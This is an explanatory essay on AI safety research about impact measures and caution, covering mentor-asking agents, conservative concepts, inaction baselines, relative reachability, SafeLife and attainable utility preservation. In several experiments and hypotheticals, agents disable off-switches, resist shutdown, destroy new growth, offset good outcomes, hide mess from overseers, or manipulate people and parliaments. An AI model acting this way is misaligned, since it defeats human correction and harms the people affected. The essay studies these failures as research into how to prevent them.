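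Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use no Bayesian world-models in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because small risks accumulate: a 99.9% chance at every step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. They assume that a mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the advice from one in the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some fixed L.

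They prove that, despite this assumption, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. Both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can fall to zero, but only if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Whether people can safely give an agent more independence therefore depends partly on how predictable its mentor is.

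Other work applies pessimism to imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives error bounds that hold after a finite time, but only for an agent that copies a demonstrator, which is easier than maximising reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy for a KL penalty, which changes the rule to "Don't do anything I might never do".

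### After the mentor has done the new thing

If the mentor brings about an unprecedented event, the first positive reward afterwards refutes the twin, which predicted that rewards would be zero from then on. The theorem then no longer gives the agent any reason to avoid the event. Defenders of the approach want this to happen. For example, once a surgeon acting as mentor has performed a new operation, the agent can perform it too if its remaining models predict a good result.

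The same release follows a bad precedent. If the mentor switches off a fire alarm once for a drill, "the alarm goes off-line" is no longer a new event. The more specific event "the alarm goes off-line while the building is full" is still new and has its own twin. But its description is longer, so that twin will usually have a lower starting weight and need a higher β.

Every action is new under some description. An operation might be the first on a patient born on a particular Tuesday, for example. With β close enough to 1, the agent takes many such descriptions into account and keeps handing control to the human. With a lower β, it ignores the complicated ones, whether or not they matter to people. Armstrong's complaint about "syntactic" formulas applies here too, because β selects novelties by the weight of a model.

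The agent treats everyone except the mentor as part of the environment. Suppose a city is about to open its first fusion power station. A world-model in which all rewards stop when the station opens will fit the evidence until the opening. If the agent keeps that model, planning for the worst case gives it a reason to delay the opening. Say it earns 0.8 at every step and gives each step 90% of the weight of the one before. In that model, its weighted average reward is 0.08 if the station opens after one more step and 0.8 if the agent prevents the opening for good.

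The safety theorem makes unprecedented sabotage unlikely, but the agent may still file a planning objection, because those have plenty of precedents. If it also keeps an opposite model, in which rewards stop unless the station opens, both choices look bad in the worst case and the agent becomes more likely to consult its mentor. If the station opens anyway, every available action has a worst-case value of zero, so the mentor takes the next step. An ordinary reward then refutes the model that predicted disaster. Pessimism with a mentor can therefore get an agent to accept other people's novelties once they exist, but it doesn't reliably stop the agent from obstructing them beforehand.

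### Conservative concepts for limited tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, approaches caution through the goal the agent learns. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains his idea of a conservative concept, which is a simple rule that includes as little as possible beyond the examples given. In its example, a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" is the obvious rule, but it also includes −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" adds only five numbers to the examples, and "primes from 3 to 19" adds only three. "Just 3, 5, 13 and 19" adds none, but it is a list rather than a simple rule.

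The same problem arises when designers teach an AI to produce smiles by showing it smiling faces. The simplest rule that fits the pictures may also fit tiny molecular smiley faces, and an AI could make far more of those. A conservative rule would count only smiles on the faces of people who feel pleasure. If the AI also planned conservatively, it would use only familiar causes of smiling. Arbital gives heroin as an example of a familiar cause, so conservatism alone doesn't solve the problem.

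The burrito example shows what designers might gain from a conservative rule. Under the simplest rule, they would have to warn the AI about poison, and one example containing botulinum toxin might not teach it to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. A conservative rule excludes all three if it stays close to the five burritos used to learn it and those were safe to eat. The rule has to describe the burritos themselves, not their images, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. In a comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Christiano describes a similar problem with a robot, which he heard about from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. The robot had learned to recognise a block in a slot, and it held the block far from the slot but where it looked to the camera as if it were inside. He thinks Finn's team fixed the problem by adding data on the position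 of the robot's joints.

In another exchange, Christiano (2016) suggests that the AI could make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like one. Yudkowsky isn't convinced that this is conservative. If the rejected examples were stale, the AI might remove all staleness and end up with something unlike any real burrito. It might also find an object whose appearance makes people feel certain that it is a burrito. Christiano doubts that the problem needs separate work if a good enough judge can evaluate the burritos during training. If the judge checks only 1% of them, it can use fifty times as much computing power on each as the AI used to make it, and still add only 50% to the total. Yudkowsky worries about poisons that the judge's builders never knew about.

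Yudkowsky intends conservative concepts for AI systems with limited tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts such systems with a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. A user might tell a task-directed AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should finish with limited effort and ask before it develops any new technology. If its impact measure had a loophole that allowed it to turn all matter into pink cars, conservative planning might still stop it, because taking stars apart for paint has no precedent. When a new method seems clearly better, the AI can flag it for the user to check.

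Restricting the AI to tasks leaves the long-term decisions to people. Christiano objects that this will soon become impractical, especially once people need other AI systems to help them decide, and those systems need human decisions too. He would rather have an AI that predicts what people would say and consults them only occasionally. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be much harder to build safely than a task-directed AI. Restricting the AI to tasks also concentrates power in its users, who, according to Arbital, will face temptation for as long as they use the system.

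### Thresholds, with doing nothing as the default

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposes testing each action for signs of danger. The AI may take an action only if it is less than a 1% match to each of several warning patterns, such as "I'm causing destruction", "the supervisor wouldn't like this" and "I'm changing my own motivation and control systems". If no action passes, the AI takes the no-op (it does nothing), which its designers have made acceptable in every situation. At least at first, people then have to keep the AI away from jobs where doing nothing is dangerous, such as driving a car or running the electricity grid.

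Suppose one of the signs is "this pushes the world into uncharted territory". An unfamiliarity penalty would reward the AI for making the world more familiar. A threshold would not, because it treats an action with a 0.2% match as no better than one with 0.9%. If the test applies only to the AI's own actions, and the no-op always passes, the thresholds give the AI no reason to stop other people's inventions, though its main goal still might.

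Byrnes also describes a version that works inside the AI's planning. He suggests that an AI will assemble each plan from familiar ideas, and that each idea will have its own reward prediction. If the AI scores a plan by the lowest of these predictions, as the lava robot did with its candidate reward functions, one low prediction is enough to rule the plan out. Alternatively, designers could detect when the predictions conflict, pause the AI and let a person decide which idea should take priority.

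The first failure Byrnes names is paralysis. Suppose the AI has fifty danger signs, and each one wrongly rules out 5% of harmless actions, independently of the others. Only about 8% of harmless actions will pass all fifty. Loosening the thresholds would let more actions through, including some dangerous ones. His remedy is to make the AI want to gather evidence that a forbidden action is acceptable, mainly by asking its supervisor. If the AI wants to stop global warming and its only good plan leads to unfamiliar situations, it has a reason to ask its supervisor whether the plan is acceptable.

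The second failure is that the AI may slant its questions to get permission. Byrnes would therefore have the AI ask by pressing a button, which sends a dump of its internal data whose contents it doesn't control. A person would examine the data with interpretability tools, which reveal what a network is computing, and adjust the AI's motivations directly. Byrnes would also train the AI not to manipulate people or sabotage its own controls.

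These remedies need interpretability tools that work on a powerful AI, and they need an exception to the danger signs. An AI that presses the button in the hope that someone will edit its motivations is arguably trying to change its own motivation system, which the third sign forbids. Doing nothing may not be neutral either, as in a case Armstrong put to Byrnes where every option leads to unfamiliar outcomes. A critic of the scheme adds that an AI searching for actions that pass hand-written tests will tend to find ones that are bad in ways the tests don't cover. On this view, the tests can only screen ideas that the AI generates by some other process, and that process would already have to be fairly safe.

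## The case for penalising the agent's own effects instead of novelty

An agent penalised for unfamiliar states loses points when the world becomes strange, even if other people made it strange. Defenders of impact measures think this is a mistake and would penalise the agent only for the difference its own actions make.

To work out what difference an agent has made, designers need a baseline and a way of measuring how far the actual world is from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated these two choices and tested them in combination. At each step their agent receives

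R − λ · d(s, b)

This is the earlier template with a different penalty. Here d is the distance between s, the state the agent's action leads to, and b, the baseline state at that moment. The formula subtracts a penalty instead of forbidding change because some tasks require change, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. With a suitable λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but the second or two saved by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

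### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Suppose a robot starts work in an office at nine, moves a desk at ten, and a visitor eats the last biscuit at eleven. If the robot is penalised at noon for differences from the starting state, it loses points for both the desk and the biscuit, so it would have scored better by stopping the visitor from eating the biscuit. Under the inaction baseline, the biscuit would have been eaten anyway, so the robot loses points only for the desk, but it keeps losing them until it puts the desk back. Under the stepwise baseline, it loses points for the desk once, at ten, and gains nothing by moving it back.

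On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase smashes three steps later, the baseline misses the damage because by then the vase would smash even if the robot did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore have the agent compare two predicted futures after each action, one in which it took the action and one in which it did nothing at that step, with the agent idle afterwards in both. The vase breaks only in the first, so the robot incurs the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

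### Measuring distance by what the agent can still reach

The simplest distance is how hard it would be to get from the current state s back to the baseline state b. Let reach(x, y) be the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route and γ is a number such as 0.99. A state ten steps away scores 0.90, and one the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty is 1 − reach(s, b). But any irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has to break one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

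Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, looks at every state the agent might want to get to:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0 ), summed over all states y

|S| is the number of possible states. The agent pays for each state that has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline.

In a small grid world used to compare the simple distance with relative reachability, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side, where it remains movable. Neither route allows an exact return to the start, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the simple distance pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines, while agents with relative reachability took the longer route.

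However, the relative reachability penalty doesn't grow in proportion to the damage. Suppose a room contains vases, each either whole or broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts half the room's possible states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking three gives 0.875. An agent that has already broken ten adds only about 0.0005 to its penalty by breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps using human feedback to learn the weights. That could correct the problem, but it would bring back the need to learn what people value.

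### The sushi and the rescued vase

Two of these grid worlds correspond to the sushi and vase examples that Stuart Armstrong used to argue for a "semantic" method. In the first, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. In the second, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off.

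Agents with relative reachability (with γ at 0.99) behaved as follows:

| Baseline | Takes the sushi from the diner | Puts the rescued vase back on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

Under the starting-state baseline, a meal is an irreversible loss, so the agent stops the diner from eating. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals, led to the same behaviour with that baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the agent leaves the diner alone but undoes its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. It saves a vase, collects its 50 points, and then puts the vase back so that it breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every step. In Arbital's example, an AI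 cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure.

These results show which incentives each design creates, but they make the successful designs look better than they are. For every combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted. They also gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Designers outside a simulation are unlikely to have such a score or such a model.

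The stepwise baseline also has a failure that doesn't show up in the three grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the baseline also includes the breakage, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. People want the agent to undo its own effect here, and the inaction baseline, unlike the stepwise one, gives it a reason to do so.

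Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to the inaction baseline in 2020. To stop an agent from returning the rescued vase to the belt, they suggest rewarding it for as long as the vase is safe, not just for the moment of rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a continuing reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage, and that it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They add that many tasks have no finished state to reward. They suggest instead that the agent use a causal model to distinguish the consequences of finishing its task, which it should leave alone, from the effects of the steps it took on the way, which it may undo. That would work for the door and the vase if someone supplied the causal model.

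### Trained agents that destroyed new growth

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried a starting-state penalty in a much more dynamic setting. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around a 26-by-26 board and earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Most boards also have green patterns that don't affect the score but tend to get wrecked by a careless agent. On some boards, devices called spawners keep producing new yellow cells at random. The agent lost λ points for every cell that came to differ from its starting state and regained them if it restored the cell.

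On boards with spawners where the task was to remove red cells, the averages over 100 levels were:

| λ | Share of task done | Damage to green patterns | Disruption of yellow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The yellow cells vary at random, so the measure is about 0.1 even when an agent leaves them alone. Agents without a penalty therefore hardly touched the new growth, while agents with a moderate penalty wiped out most of it. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty encouraged agents to destroy newly grown patterns to bring the board closer to its original state, and that such an agent would rather destroy a spawner than let it produce anything. Agents with the moderate penalty also took about 990 steps per level, compared with 130 for agents without one. With λ at 1.5,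 agents achieved almost nothing of either kind.

The effect was much weaker when the task was to create patterns. Disruption of the yellow growth stayed near 0.1 until λ reached 1.5, and then rose only to 0.27. Perhaps agents trained to remove patterns had already learned the skills needed to interfere.

This is evidence against the starting-state baseline, and so against penalties with a fixed reference distribution, which share its fault, but not against the inaction baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley used inaction only to score the finished agents, because training with it would have required giving each agent a full simulation of its board.

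### A test for interference

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also contains a formal definition of interference. Take away the agent's task reward, so that only the safety term remains, whether that is a penalty or a bonus. Let W(π) be the expected total of that term, with later steps discounted, if the agent follows policy π from the start. Let π₀ be the default policy, such as doing nothing. The safety term creates an interference incentive if there is any policy π for which

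W(π) > W(π₀)

An agent with no task should have no reason to act. If it can still gain by acting, the safety term must be creating the incentive. The penalty on unfamiliar states does this in the uploading example. With the penalty alone, doing nothing scores 0.4 × (−300) = −120, while reliably preventing uploading scores 0.

Their own safety term is a bonus for being able to carry out tasks that people might set later. On this view, breaking a vase matters because somebody may want to put flowers in it. By itself, the bonus also fails the test. Suppose an old world will permanently turn into a new one unless the agent stops it. If the agent stops the change, it can still reach the new world later, so both kinds of future task remain possible. With γ at 0.99, the agent gains by stopping the change unless tasks that need the new world are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need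 the old one.

They fix this by counting a future task only to the extent that the agent could have done it from the baseline. The bonus for each task becomes γ^max(N, N₀), where N is the number of steps the task would take from the actual state and N₀ the number from the inaction baseline. Once the diner would have eaten the sushi, N₀ is infinite and the bonus is zero, so the agent gains nothing by saving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy can then score higher than doing nothing on the safety term, if nothing in the environment happens by chance. In a new version of the sushi world, where interfering meant a longer walk, agents without the baseline interfered in every episode, while agents with it never did. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the interference rates were 0.64 per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

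Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person who walks through a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, and the agent is penalised whenever the vase is broken in only one of the actual and imagined worlds. If chance events are independent in the two worlds, an idle agent is penalised 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An agent that guards the vase is penalised only 10% of the time, so it has a reason to get in the person's way. Krakovna and colleagues would use the same random outcomes in both worlds, so that an idle agent is never penalised, but they don't know how to do that outside a simulation.

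### Uploading with an inaction baseline

In the earlier example, uploading had a reward of 100, λ was 10, and there was a 0.4 chance that people would upload themselves if the agent did nothing. Now the distance between a world with uploading and one without it is 30 in either direction, and the agent's penalty is proportional to how far it shifts the probability of uploading.

| Choice | Expected reward | Penalty | Score |
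|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| Prevent uploading | 0 | 10 × 30 × 0.4 = 120 | −120 |
| Make uploading certain | 100 | 10 × 30 × 0.6 = 180 | −80 |

The agent permits uploading but will not help with it.

The penalty can also protect people from an error in the learned reward. If the agent wrongly rates uploading at −50, then without the penalty it would prefer preventing uploading, which scores 0, to doing nothing, which scores −20. With the penalty, prevention scores −120, so the agent does nothing. This protection fails only if the agent rates uploading below −300.

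This works because the distance counts in both directions, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. In the example of the old and new worlds, an agent that brings about the irreversible change receives a penalty of 0.5 under relative reachability, because the old world is now out of reach, while an agent that stops other people from bringing it about receives a penalty of only 0.005, because the new world is one step further away. Relative reachability gives the agent no reason to interfere, but if the agent's task does, the measure does very little to restrain it.

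In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues saw agents block a human decision in this way in a grid world with an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline and γ at 0.99, agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch. Agents also penalised for gaining options left it alone, though that penalty also discourages an agent from creating useful new options. The formal definition of interference doesn't cover the disabled switch, because the agent's motive for disabling it came from the task and not from the safety term.

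### What would have happened otherwise

The figure of +40 depends on knowing what people would do if the agent did nothing. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggests that they would probably decide the design didn't work and try another one, so the baseline has to include whatever the next AI does.

Arbital describes a related loophole that Armstrong noticed. If two AIs have the same task and each would take over if the other stopped, each can reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing. Both then count themselves as having no impact, whatever they do together, so they could jointly block uploading without either being penalised.

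Inaction is also too lenient a baseline when doing nothing is dangerous. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it stops steering. If the penalty compares each of its actions with doing nothing at that moment, the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested, that the baseline should be a policy known to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues hold that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the baseline is meant to avoid penalising the agent for harms it didn't cause.

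The default is a better baseline than a safe policy for avoiding interference. If the safe policy would have rescued a vase, an agent that leaves the vase alone departs from the baseline and is penalised. The agent is also penalised for allowing any other change that the designers' idea of a safe policy would have prevented, and a cautious designer's safe policy might well prevent uploading.

### When every action has a large effect

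Arbital's warning that every action may incur the maximum penalty also applies to comparisons with inaction. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, chooses Alice over Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. A comparison with the world in which the AI stayed idle therefore counts the change in who holds office as an effect of making breakfast.

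Lindner and colleagues explain that if walking across a room disturbs next year's weather as much as a serious accident would, both incur about the same penalty. The agent does nothing if λ is high, and if λ is low enough to let it move, the penalty can't distinguish harmful effects from ordinary disturbances.

Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. Before the election, apricots and biscuits leave Alice with about the same chance, so the breakfast counts as a small effect. Their AI maximises its task reward minus a penalty, and the penalty depends on two forecasts of the future, one given that the AI was switched on (X) and one given that it wasn't (¬X). To keep the second forecast meaningful, they would send the switching-on signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Each forecast covers millions or billions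 of broad facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest gap between the forecasts:

max over w of | P(w | X) − P(w | ¬X) |

Here w is one combination of values for all those facts. The hope is that no AI could seize control of the world without affecting some of those facts.

The formula catches an AI that forces the world into one particular state, but not one that replaces many possible states with many others. Suppose the future would have been one of a million equally likely combinations, and the AI moves it to a different million. The largest gap in any combination's probability is then one in a million, even though none of the original combinations can still happen. Adding up the gaps would fix this. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula might work, and they offer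 several other measures. Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of nobody who had built an impact measure that way.

Arbital raises the worry that an AI which counts only foreseeable effects might release poison as long as it couldn't tell who would be hurt. A list of facts that includes the total number of deaths would catch this, because the AI can predict the total without knowing who will die. But predictability doesn't determine which facts belong on the list. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss an AI that predicts its actions will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years, because they have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that an impact measure has to include some idea of what people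 care about.

### Clinging to the status quo, or getting others to change it

Suppose a robot pushes a vase to one side, and a person then decides to break it. She couldn't have broken it where it stood before. If the robot is penalised for her decision, it has a reason to control what people do after it acts. Turner calls this clinginess. If the robot isn't penalised, it can get people to do damage on its behalf, which is known as scapegoating.

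Turner's proposal is close to the stepwise baseline. At each step the agent compares what would happen if it took its next action and then stopped with what would happen if it stopped now, with people reacting in their own way in each case. The agent is penalised for an effect only if the action causes it and it actually occurs under the whole plan, so a robot that pushes a vase off a table and catches it is not penalised. If a person decides to break a vase, that effect counts as hers. Turner thinks this solves clinginess but allows scapegoating, and that the two may be ends of a single scale. The only way he knows to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who simply chooses to after the agent has acted is to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

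A commenter on his post isn't sure that the choice is so stark, because holding people in stasis is itself a very large effect, and an agent penalised for people's reactions might avoid influencing them. The commenter sees a different trade-off, in which the stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but permits manipulation and the inaction baseline does the reverse, and wonders whether designers could combine them. Turner replies that he can't see how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

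In the uploading example, exempting people's decisions from the penalty gives the agent a reason to interfere again. An agent that wrongly rates uploading at −50 would incur a penalty of 120 for sabotaging the laboratory, so it leaves the laboratory alone. But if it can persuade a parliament to ban uploading, and the ban counts as parliament's own decision, it incurs no penalty and scores 0, which is better than the −20 it would score by staying idle. An agent with an accurate reward could also campaign for uploading without a penalty and score 100. People might be glad of that campaign, but the penalty would be zero whether or not the campaign was honest.

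### Exceptions for effects that people choose

An agent that won't help with uploading also won't deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving the Earth is an enormous effect. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this and propose deliberate exceptions. They argue that people can often describe the specific benefit they want, even though they can't list every harm in advance.

The simplest exception excludes the AI's written output from the comparison. The AI must then keep all its other effects small, but that output may still be dangerous.

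A more careful exception relies on an announcement. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device would have picked one if the AI had been off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, its owners announce that the advice was good. The AI then compares only worlds where they make this announcement. The owners had a one in a thousand chance of getting the best stock without the AI, so a world where the AI advised them well has to look like one where they were lucky. The AI can make the good outcome much more likely, but it can't leave other large traces.

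Uploading suits this method because people already have a 0.4 chance of managing it alone. If the announcement is "people have uploaded themselves", the AI is no longer penalised for making that happen, and helping scores +100 instead of −80. But the same exception removes the penalty for preventing uploading, because the AI compares only worlds where uploading occurs, however rare it makes them. An agent that wrongly rates uploading at −50 would score about 0 by preventing it and −20 by doing nothing. Designers would have to make the exception cover causing uploading but not preventing it, which the formula as written does not do.

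In Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, help aim a laser. The laser needs both an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to hit the asteroid. Alice supplies x and cares only about worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so her correct answer has almost no effect. Bob reasons the same way about y. Both AIs are actually switched on, so the laser hits the asteroid, and neither has a reason to do anything else that would have a large effect.

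The arrangement fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, since each would have to explain away the evidence that the other is running. The researchers considered having each AI learn a general idea of low impact from the worlds its goal covers, where the other AI is off, and then apply it everywhere. They found no simple way to exclude contrived ideas such as "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which fits those worlds perfectly.

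All these exceptions also require people to have thought of the benefit beforehand. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The penalty would discourage the AI from using it because nobody had asked for it.

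## Attainable utility preservation and whether it lets the world change

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent when its action changes how well it could pursue goals other than its own. Turner proposed it after deciding that the dilemma between clinginess and scapegoating came from trying to measure effects on the world at all. The AUP formula depends only on what the agent could still achieve, and has no term for what the world looks like or who changed it.

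### From an unknown goal to a formula

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward, watch the agent optimise it, and then correct their mistakes. They can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but the correction comes too late if the robot has broken expensive equipment on the way.

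The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has written that goal down yet. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for some goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. For the correct goal, the damage done by an action would be Q(s, ∅) − Q(s, a), where ∅ is the no-op. Designers can't calculate this without knowing the goal. They calculate the change for a set of other goals, known as auxiliary goals, because an action that ruins equipment or floods a floor gets in the way of many goals at once. The average size of the change is the penalty:

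R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the n auxiliary goals

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could get 10 points for either if it did nothing now. An action would raise the first value to 12 and lower the second to 7, an average absolute change of 2.5. With λ at 2, the penalty is 5, so a task reward of 4 becomes a score of −1. Doing nothing scores 0 if it earns no task reward, so the agent does nothing.

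The 2019 version divides the total change by the total the agent could attain after a no-op. Here the result is 5/20, so the same λ subtracts only 0.5 from the reward and the agent acts. A value of λ from one version therefore can't be carried over to the other.

The decision in this example depends on counting the gain. If the formula counted only losses, the average would be 1.5, the penalty 3 and the score +1, so the agent would go ahead. The penalty discourages an agent from becoming more capable because, as Turner and colleagues point out, people must remain able to correct it. An agent that hides to avoid shutdown keeps its ability to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

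In Turner's example, an agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent is running and 0 if it is off. The agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to a person switching it off, so each goal is worth 0.05 if the agent does nothing. Disabling the switch would raise each value to 1, an average change of 0.95. Shutting itself down would lower each value to 0, an average change of 0.05. Both actions incur a penalty, but leaving the decision to the person does not.

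The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and anything else that helps with most goals. Turner also proved that any action that changes how well an agent can pursue its own goal changes how well it could pursue at least one other. If the auxiliary set contained every goal a computer could evaluate, every useful action would be penalised. The proof doesn't guarantee this for a set of five or thirty goals.

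### Why a strange world costs nothing

A penalty of −log p(s) keeps lowering an agent's reward for as long as an unfamiliar machine stands in the town square. AUP compares two futures that both start from the present, so a machine that is already there appears in both, and its presence alone adds no penalty.

Suppose the town is about to build the machine, which will lower one of the agent's auxiliary values from 10 to 4. If the agent does nothing, its penalty is |4 − 4| = 0. If it stops the town, the value stays at 10 and the penalty is |10 − 4| = 6. This penalty therefore gives the agent a reason not to interfere, unlike the novelty penalty, which gave it a reason to stop the machine.

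AUP also passes the formal test for interference that Krakovna and colleagues proposed. Without a task reward, doing nothing always scores 0 and no action can score higher. This holds even when events depend on chance, because the formula compares expected values. The agent therefore has no reason to guard a vase against a passer-by who might knock it over.

But if the machine doesn't affect what the agent itself can achieve, AUP doesn't penalise the agent for stopping it. An agent whose learned reward wrongly counts against the machine will then stop it if doing so takes little enough effort. AUP gives an agent no reason to freeze the world, but it may not prevent an agent from doing so if its task gives it a reason.

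People's reactions complicate this. Suppose a messy way of doing the task would raise the chance that people switch the agent off from 1% to 6%, and each auxiliary goal is worth 10 to a running agent. The expected change in each goal's value is 0.5, which gives the agent a reason either to be tidy or to make the mess where nobody will see it. Turner expected agents to avoid behaviour that people would disapprove of, but to do small bad things if they were practically sure of escaping notice.

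His remedy, which he calls intent verification, adds a large penalty to any step that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This rules out steps whose only purpose is to reduce the measured impact. I doubt it rules out secrecy, because doing the task secretly still advances it.

### Five small grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five levels, each with one side effect to avoid: permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Finishing the task earned 1 point, and causing the side effect subtracted 2 points from a score the agent never saw. The main agents had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning random rewards to states.

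| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, looking several steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, comparing one step only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
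| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The pallet level tests whether the agent interferes with other people's changes. The agent with no penalty passes it, because nothing in its task gives it a reason to block the pallet. The level therefore shows that AUP with a suitable baseline doesn't create a motive to interfere, but it doesn't show that AUP can overcome one. The off-switch level is a better test of restraint, because the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch.

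The one-step agent fails there because its penalty is far too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing makes it worth 249, since the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The formula therefore gives a difference of only 1, although the choice is between 250 and almost nothing. The successful agents look further ahead and assume that they stay idle after the current step, as Krakovna and colleagues' agents do. Under that assumption, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so the difference is large.

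In the crate level, as few as five random goals kept the agent from pushing the crate into the corner. None of the goals was specifically about side effects, which supports the idea that an agent able to pursue one goal tends to be able to pursue others. However, the successful planning agents had perfect models of these tiny worlds, and only one thing could go wrong in each level.

### AUP in SafeLife

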